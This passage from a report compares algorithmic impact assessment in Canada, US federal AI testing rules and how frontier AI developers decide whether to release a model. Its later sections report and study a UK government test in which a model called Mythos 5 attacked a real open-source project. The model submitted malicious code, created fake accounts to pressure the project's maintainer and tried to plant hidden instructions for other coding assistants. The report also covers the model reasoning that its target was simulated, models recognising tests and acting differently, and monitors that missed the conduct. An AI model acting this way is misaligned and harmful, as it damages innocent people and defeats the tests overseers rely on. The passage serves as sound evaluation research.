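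The mitigation answers are worth up to 77 points. They cover matters such as whom the department consulted, how it checks its data for bias, whether the system keeps an audit trail and how a client can challenge a decision. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, it deducts 15% from its raw score. In practice it needs 62 points, and 61 earns no deduction at all. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the impact level, and the directive attaches duties to each level:

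| Level | Score | Peer review | Notice to clients | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | The system may make it |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Yes | The system may make it |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Yes | A person must make it |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | Yes | A person must make it |

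Other duties apply at every level, including legal advice, testing, monitoring and a way to contest decisions. No score by itself prevents a launch. The Canadian score, like the Pentagon's contractor score, is a weighted sum of the organisation's own answers, but a bad Canadian result brings more duties, while a bad Pentagon result can mean lost contracts.

### How better answers can remove the reviewer

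Suppose a department builds software that decides which home-repair grant applications go straight to payment and which go to an officer. The team's risk answers give a raw score of 48, and its first mitigation answers earn 57 points. The team then writes a procedure for checking data for bias, adds a plan for recording feedback from consultations, and updates the matching answers, which adds five points to its mitigation score.

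| | First answers | Revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 48 of 169 | 48 of 169 |
| Mitigation score | 57 of 77 (74%) | 62 of 77 (81%) |
| Deduction | None | 7.2 |
| Current score | 48 (28.4%) | 40.8 (24.1%) |
| Level | II | I |
| Peer review | Required | Not required |

Nobody has run the software on a single application. The department has a procedure for checking the data, but it need not have checked any. By describing its safeguards more favourably, it has also avoided review by an outside expert who might have asked whether they work.

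The deduction lowers a project's level only when the raw score is near a boundary, at about 44 to 49, 87 to 99 or 129 to 149, which is roughly 40 of the 170 possible scores. A drop from Level III to Level II keeps the peer review but removes the requirement that a person make the final decision. Rewarding mitigation is defensible, since an audit trail and a working appeals process protect people, but it would be safer to let these measures reduce a project's duties only after somebody had seen them work.

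A second weakness is that the Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where not knowing earns no credit, but it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions. A department with a raw score of 90 would be at Level III, but if it were unsure about answers worth six of those points, it would report 84 and fall to Level II.

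Departments complete the questionnaire twice, once at the start of design and again before the system goes into use. The second round should catch promises the team didn't keep, if the team is willing to correct its earlier answers. The Secretariat asks departments to have documentary evidence ready "upon request", so most answers start as unverified claims and may stay that way.

In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a published assessment from the employment insurance programme gave a system a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which would be 18% and 38% on the current scale. The mitigation score was below the threshold, but this had no consequences for the department because the raw score already put the system at Level I, which requires neither peer review nor notice.

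### How many departments file, and who reviews them

Departments were slow to complete the assessments, which were required for tools put into use after April 2020. The Logic found that they had completed only two by the time of its first report, and still only two when it checked again the following year.

Counting the assessments missing today would require a list of every system that should have one. Canada published something close to this in November 2025, a register of federal AI systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, and found that 86% of the systems serve internal users. Many of these probably fall outside the directive, but an internal tool can still support a decision about a member of the public. Neither the full 409 nor the 57 or so systems that don't serve internal users is therefore the right number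 to compare with the published assessments.

The register also contains little information about systems that departments never disclosed. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the register as an early version, assembled from existing sources that include the impact assessments. If a department failed to file an assessment, its system therefore had one fewer way of getting onto the list. Nobody appears to have published a count of missing assessments.

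Das and colleagues are more worried about what the entries leave out, arguing that the register describes the technology in detail but obscures the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to operate it. They studied the descriptions, not the offices where people use the systems, so they can't say whether those safeguards exist, and neither can a citizen who reads the register.

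Peer review should help from Level II upwards. A specialist could notice, for example, that the grant software learned from applications in one province and will process applications from all of them. She can find gaps in the plan if the department gives her the design documents, and she can measure how often the model is wrong if she gets the model and some old applications. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* leaves it to the department to contact and select its reviewers, so peer review has some of the same problems as the audits in Gujarat, where factories picked their own auditors. The consultation paper for Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review and the timing of publication as challenges.

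A vendor's test report is better evidence than a ticked box, but someone still has to act on what is missing from it. Ontario, which has its own provincial AI directive, uses facial recognition to verify people who register for online services. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the ministry had not addressed gaps in the vendor's test reports and that the system needed more testing for bias.

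### What American agencies must do

The American rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. The memo was issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Canada has four levels, while the memo mainly separates "high-impact" uses of AI from all others. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, safety, or access to jobs and government services. A use can qualify even if a person approves each decision.

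High-impact uses must meet seven minimum practices. Two belong before launch:

- **Pre-deployment testing.** The agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in the real world, and plan how to reduce the risks. If it can't see the vendor's model or code, it can query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and collect the results.
- **An impact assessment.** The agency must document the purpose, the data, the costs and the possible effects on people's rights. Somebody at the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

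The other five are monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a chance to appeal where appropriate, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The memo sets no minimum accuracy, so an agency could test a system, get a poor result and still meet the testing requirement. The official who signs would then have to decide whether the result was good enough.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices, and they had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply. This is a much stronger consequence than Canada's extra duties or New York City's requirement to publish an audit.

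The two main exceptions are for pilots and waivers. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. After a written risk assessment, the officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The memo has no procedure for extending the deadline. Its section on high-impact uses does not apply to the intelligence agencies, and none of the memo covers AI in national security systems.

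### 445 high-impact uses and 318 blank answers

Agencies report their AI uses in public inventories, which OMB combines into one file. The 2025 file lists 3,611 uses from 41 agencies, which classified 445 of them (12%) as high-impact. Government Executive (2026) reports that 215 of the 445 belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, compiled by a small independent website, counts the answers to each question about safeguards. For pre-deployment testing they were:

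| Answer | High-impact uses | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Testing done | 45 | The agency claims to have tested |
| In progress | 82 | The agency admits that testing is unfinished |
| Blank | 318 | Nothing about whether anyone tested |

Agencies said they had completed testing for about 10% of high-impact uses, but some of the other 90% may also have been tested. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires answers about safeguards only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. The total also includes uses in development or in pilots, for which agencies may leave the testing question blank.

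The VA had 215 high-impact uses, but only about 94 were in full deployment before the April deadline, so it did not have to answer the questions for roughly 120 of them.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) uses a better denominator, deployed high-impact uses, and finds that more than 85% of them lacked some required information about safeguards. Missing answers are harder to excuse after deployment, but the figure still doesn't measure the share of uses that lacked tests. The form has nine questions about safeguards, so a use with a thorough test report but no answer about appeals would count among the 85%.

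Only deployed systems had to answer, so many of the 82 uses with testing "in progress" probably went into operation before their pre-deployment testing was finished. This may not have broken the rules, because agencies were still within the memo's one-year grace period. But for those systems, the test could no longer serve as a gate to deployment.

On the form, agencies report even their testing as a multiple-choice answer. They are not asked when they tested, which version they used, how many cases they tried or what went wrong.

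### What happened on 3 April 2026

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies around the deadline and compared their replies with their inventories. The main results, as they stood in April, were:

| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
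| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use; paused or stopped any uses that fell short |
| NASA | Told reporters that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed monitoring as unfinished and independent review as not done |
| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
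| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

AI Analytics counted 114 high-impact uses at Justice, 55 at Homeland Security and two at Health and Human Services. The agencies in the last row therefore accounted for at least 171 of the 445, or 38%. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people by photographing them. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that parts of the Justice Department missed the deadline for their assessments and described the work as in progress.

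Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain a late inventory but is a weaker excuse for late testing. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out to FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since the Biden administration issued its version in March 2024.

FedScoop found one waiver in use. The Energy Department had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it didn't classify the tool as high-impact. There were no formal extensions, although several agencies in effect gave themselves more time. Waivers were probably rare because agencies with unfinished work left the fields blank or marked them "in progress" without asking for an exception, not because nearly every system complied.

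The VA's update is the most encouraging result, because it covers more systems than any other agency's and some of them help doctors review breast exams and colonoscopies. It also shows how quickly a compliance figure can change. The combined file appears to predate the update, and the VA's earlier inventory seems to have lacked these fields. If so, the update alone would cut the number of blank testing answers from 318 to 228. The 90 new answers may describe a mix of tests from years ago and tests from March, but the number of blanks would fall by the same amount regardless of when the tests were done. Nobody appears to have published a new government-wide count since April.

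### Avoiding the label

An agency can also avoid the testing requirement by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The Energy Department's two relabelled uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. Relabelling them may have been a sensible correction, since an assistant that drafts emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision. But an agency could relabel a riskier system in the same way, with much less effort than testing it.

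The memo lists categories of AI that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless an official explains in writing why a particular use is not. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies rebutted the presumption for 110 uses, about one for every four they accepted as high-impact. Brookings matched uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that counted as risky under the old rules, 175 were classed as high-impact under the new ones and 32 were not, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. Another eight were classed as high-impact after not counting as risky before. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

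Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, called that test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her question is easier to answer, but it would also cover many more systems, including trivial ones, and agencies that struggled with 445 would have to assess them all. A two-step form could address this by applying a short test to any AI that contributes to a decision and the full set of practices to those that could do serious harm.

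Employers in New York City can similarly avoid the city's audit law by giving a hiring score slightly less weight. Federal hiring tools may now avoid scrutiny too. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised in August that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact. The EU generally classifies tools that evaluate job applicants as high-risk.

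### What the inspectors general found

Inspectors general oversee federal agencies from within and can ask for the records behind an inventory. Two of them published reports on AI in September 2026.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) had identified no high-impact AI uses, but its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency had also left a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans out of its inventory. The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The pilot might have been exempt from the minimum practices, but OMB requires agencies to list pilots. The SBA's failure to identify any high-impact uses was therefore not evidence that it had no risky AI. The agency accepted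 all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

The tax inspector general examined five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Staff said they had checked the quality of the data for them, but only one of the five had documents describing the testing, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). The inspector general concluded that managers had not made documentation a priority, although the managers agreed that better records would probably improve decisions about risk.

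Five cases are too few to estimate a rate for the whole government, but they show a third possibility besides "tested" and "not tested", in which staff did some checks but kept no record. The staff may be telling the truth, but the official who signs for the risk can't see what they checked, and nobody can repeat the same checks after the model changes to see whether it has become worse.

The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for its "currently deployed" high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the April deadline. Unless waivers covered those uses, the memo required the agency to stop them in April, but they seem to have stayed in service.

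The public inventory would not have shown all of this. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65 of the 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025 were exempt from public reporting because they were either too sensitive or research and development. The only outside check on those uses is an auditor with access to the agency's files.

OMB could make the public part more useful by requiring agencies to answer one question they can now leave blank. The form could make them choose between "tested", "not tested", "not yet deployed" and "waived", and give the date of any test and the version tested. Inspectors general could then ask to see the results for a random sample of the uses marked "tested".

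## How frontier AI developers decide whether to release a model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and the companies that develop them also assess them before launch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write and amend the rules they apply to their own models, whereas a Canadian department answers questions written by the Treasury Board.

All three companies follow much the same four steps. Each company describes a dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold, and tests whether a new model has it. If the model has the ability, or the company can't rule it out, the model needs stronger safeguards. These often include classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Senior staff then decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

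| | Anthropic (July 2026 policy) | OpenAI (April 2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (September 2025 policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research |
| What follows from crossing a threshold | Planned safeguards and a published analysis of the risk | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development too at "Critical" | A safety case, which is a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before public launch |
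| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines most of its thresholds qualitatively. A model crosses the lowest one if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. Careful experts could disagree about whether the same test results show significant help.

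A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include AI's own work. Doubling the pace means making two normal years of progress in one. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold.

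Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised its research threshold twice and its threshold for novel weapons once. Under the July revision, a model doesn't cross the research threshold if its work merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. That may well be the right definition, but Anthropic decides what counts as a crossing and would also have to strengthen its safeguards if one occurred.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

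Anthropic's policy used to set a clear condition for a model to fail. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this condition as a binary trigger: if a model reached a set level of ability and Anthropic was not sure it would be safe, Anthropic would halt its training. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, similarly describe a policy that matched each capability level to the measures needed to keep risk acceptable and included a commitment to pause.

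Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and doesn't commit Anthropic to meeting the industry standard alone.

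This is a real problem, and Anthropic wasn't the first to address it in a policy. OpenAI's 2025 framework already said the company could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But a company has the most to lose from a pause, and is most tempted to skip it, when rivals are close behind, so a commitment that lapses under competition doesn't bind the company in the situation it was written for.

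Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both limited to models that cross the automated-research threshold. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which seems the most likely of the dangerous cases. In all other situations, Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

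The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He credits the company for saying so openly, since it could have broken the old promise quietly or rewritten it just before a launch.

In exchange, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, which safeguards are in place and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Unlike MORSECORP's whistleblower, they have no prospect of a share in a settlement, but the policy promises to protect them from retaliation.

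Anthropic will also pay for an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. The review could establish that the required people signed the required report, but it doesn't cover whether their decision was sound.

### One model released in two forms

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a new model along with a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model comes in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards. The July 2026 policy was in force, so the release decision can be followed through the four steps.

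Anthropic had defined its thresholds mostly in words, so before testing began there was no agreed score at which the model would cross the weapons threshold. Deciding whether it had crossed would therefore require judgement.

Measurement mattered most at the evaluation step, because tests produce scores that staff can compare with those of earlier models. But even at this step, Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which tests or scores count. The company used prespecified evaluations until October 2024, when it dropped them because they might miss new risks or be too cautious. Its staff now have to argue that a model is safe enough, using whatever evidence they think is relevant. They can use a better test as soon as one exists, but nobody outside the company knows beforehand which result would stop a launch.

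The choice of safeguards depended on both measurement and judgement. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same underlying abilities but different classifiers, so a test of ability can't have decided which version the public would get. Engineers can measure how often a classifier stops known tricks, and the policy requires classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's first generation. Anthropic must still judge how much protection is enough for millions of users. Blocking cybersecurity tasks at all was also a judgement, because none of the policy's thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks.

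Sign-off at Anthropic is largely a matter of judgement. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves release decisions based on the company's risk assessments, and together with the chief executive has the final word on whether those assessments are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, have to approve a Risk Report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

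Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the month before the launch, indicates what the two officials had to weigh. It argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely", that known misalignment would cause little harm, and that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

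Test scores informed the decision at several points, but under this policy no score could have stopped the release on its own. The stakes were high. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside review on the forum LessWrong, rates Fable 5.1 as the most capable publicly available model at its release, by a healthy margin.

### What Mythos 5 did in a government test

Anthropic had put the previous model, Mythos 5, through its pre-deployment gate three months earlier. When it launched the model in June, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them misuse the model. The level was similar to that of an older model, Opus 4.8.

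In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Mythos 5 a common hacking exercise in which the model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and the cyber safeguards that come with Fable 5 were off. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet.

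On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Staff then reviewed 122 runs of the exercise by several models. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that in ten of these runs, a model had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs.

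In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they depend on, as the LiteLLM malware did. It submitted malicious code to a real project unrelated to the exercise, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to pass hidden instructions to other AI coding assistants. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

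The institute acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American about this and similar incidents at AI companies.

### Calling an attack harmful, then attacking

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) examines why the model did it. The researchers work at the institute, so they had the full transcripts, including the model's written reasoning.

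When a long task fills a model's working memory, the software condenses the work so far into a summary and the model continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns or asked it directly whether an attack was within the rules and would harm a real person. A simulator with no internet connection supplied all the responses, so the replays could not hurt anyone.

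After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 additions it still attacked in every run the researchers observed.

They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 31%). That rate is alarming under an explicit ban, but it is also a very large drop. The ban usually stopped the model, whereas evidence that somebody would get hurt changed only its answers.

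Assessors who questioned Mythos 5 about this attack at a release gate would therefore have recorded the right answers. Similarly, UnitedHealth's written policy required multi-factor authentication on the kind of portal that criminals entered, but that portal did not have it. A model's good answer is evidence at the claimed grade, and assessors have to run the task to see what the model does.

The model's reasoning suggests how the gap arises. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was a simulated character planted as a target, partly because the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. A human programmer who uses the assistant would have the same file, so it is no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. All the invalid arguments they found, across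 all models, were for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a trained tendency to finish the task. The one-sidedness of the errors is good evidence for their view, since honest mistakes should sometimes have pointed the other way. Lack of ability is a poor explanation, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors. The edited summary contradicted itself in places, as the model noticed, which complicates this interpretation. Still, a careful worker whose notes conflicted on whether she was about to attack a stranger would stop and ask.

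Other models had the same gap. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

### Eight models and two kinds of zero

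The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They switched off the models' cyber classifiers for these exercises too.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
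| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's assessment in June had rated Mythos 5 about as well behaved as Opus 4.8, but in the institute's exercises Mythos 5 carried out the attack more than seven times as often. This shows that a model can look fine on a broad average of misbehaviour and still commit one serious kind much more often than its predecessor. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the institute designed its exercises around a well-known failure.

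The two zeros at the bottom of the table also have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly declined because the attack was wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of obstacles, such as not seeing how to carry out the attack. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might succeed, and OpenAI's two later models did have higher rates.

Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low because the model often ran out of room for its work before the exercise ended. Its rate could have been higher in longer runs. This elicitation problem affects tests of dangerous skills even more. A tester may have a few weeks with a model and a basic set of tools, but once the model is public, thousands of people can spend months improving the prompts and tools around it.

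Anthropic's first policy required spending 1% of computing power on elicitation. In 2024 the company replaced this rule with a requirement to match the effort that potential attackers would probably make. The new requirement is closer to what matters, but an outsider could have checked the old one.

Testers can also make too few attempts. Suppose a model can carry out one step of a cyberattack in 5% of tries. All of the first ten tries will fail about 60% of the time, and the tester may record that the model can't do it. An attacker who can see whether each try worked will keep going, and 100 tries would give a 99.4% chance of at least one success.

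A developer can't rule out a dangerous capability with a test that has become too easy, or saturated. If one model answers 94 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 97, the small rise could hide a large gain in ability, because the test has almost no hard questions left. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter weapons safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out the need for them, although it hadn't established that they were needed. That was the right way to treat an inconclusive test. A gate that passed any model not proven dangerous would have let Claude Opus 4 through without those safeguards.

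### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The test overstates the danger if the model attacks more freely than it would in real life because its targets seem simulated, and understates it if the model behaves better than usual because somebody seems to be checking its conduct.

Models have quickly become better at recognizing tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at knowing when it was being tested, and reports that Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, appeared to notice more often than Opus 4.6. In the institute's 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left the model out of the replays. Its 32% attack rate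 is hard to interpret, although the attacks broke the rules of the exercise even if nothing was real.

In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended. Anthropic's later models mentioned this much more often and attacked much less, so the institute can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognizing the test.

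Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it recognised a test, and was otherwise as likely to attack as Mythos 5. To bring the rate down from 60% to 0.3%, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs. That is possible, since a model may notice a test without writing that down, but 99.5% is a very high rate, so some of the improvement is probably real. However, Mythos 5.1 also attacked frequently in the replays, where it started from the notes of an attack already under way, so it would be a mistake to treat 0.3% as its general rate.

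### No failures in 30 trials

A model can pass every trial and still have a substantial failure rate. Suppose a developer runs 30 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%.

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials. The exact figures are:

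| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

A model with a 1% failure rate has a 74% chance of getting through 30 trials without a failure, but over 10,000 uses it would fail about 100 times. Those failures would be a nuisance if they were badly formatted tables, but a catastrophe for the developer, and perhaps for other people, if they were attempts to plant malicious code.

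The July test shows how easily a smaller test could have missed the problem. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have seen no unsanctioned action 31% of the time. The attack on the maintainer happened in only one run. If that is close to the true rate, a test of 30 runs would have missed it about half the time.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a prompt happens to avoid the model's weak spot, all thirty runs of it will be clean. GPT-5.5, for example, delivered no malicious code in the 100 exercises, so a simple calculation would put its failure rate below about 3%. Yet it frequently went on attacking in the replays of the July incident. The bound may have been correct for the exercises, but a customer could not have used it to predict what the model would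 do when it picked up a half-finished attack.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic pointed out the test conditions but also called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. The company and the institute shared their findings while working on separate reports, and both reports were published on 23 October.

By then Anthropic had also investigated its own incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the repository that had carried the LiteLLM malware. Anthropic found that Claude repeatedly tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, so its tests had detected the tendencies before release, but not their full severity.

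Mythos 5's release is less clearly a false pass. The policy's threshold for misaligned AI concerns sabotage that could make a global catastrophe substantially more likely, and an attack on one programmer's project falls well short of that. Public users also got Fable 5, which has the safeguards that the institute had switched off. Anthropic may have followed its policy correctly and still released a model with a serious fault, in which case the problem lies partly in the policy's requirements.

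Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for bad behaviour by its models after the fact, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning relies partly on the model's own account of what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues report, citing Anthropic's analysis, that this monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in the company's incident, because the model's reasoning contained an innocent explanation for it.

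UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It adds that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation. This seems right, given that Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation when its target was real.

### Why let companies run the gate at all?

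The best argument for company-run gates is that developers have more access than outside evaluators. A developer has the training data, every earlier version of the model, records of how staff use it, and models that nobody outside has seen. The institute had unusual access for this investigation, including the models' full reasoning, but its researchers still couldn't say with much confidence why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, because they lacked information about its training. Anthropic has that information and could investigate the behavior itself.

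Company rules can also change quickly. Anthropic has amended its policy four times since the February rewrite, once because discussion had exposed a problem with a threshold, while the EU's high-risk duties will start more than three years after they became law. Quick changes are an advantage only if they improve the rules, and the February rewrite removed a promise that had become inconvenient.

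The gates sometimes lead companies to delay or restrict a release. Mythos 5 went at first only to selected partners, according to *Behold Mythos!*, and the public version came with extra precautions that Anthropic admits could interfere with legitimate work. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years, which anyone could download and modify, to run more safety tests. It released the model the following month. Cases like these are evidence that the process affects release decisions, but weaker evidence that it stops the right models, because a company can also restrict a product for reasons of cost, capacity or publicity, and outsiders see only the reason it gives.

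A launch gate also does not cover how a model is used before launch. Developers first use new models inside the company, where the models may help write the code and run the tests for their successors. Anthropic reviews models before internal use, but if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and can use the model during that time.

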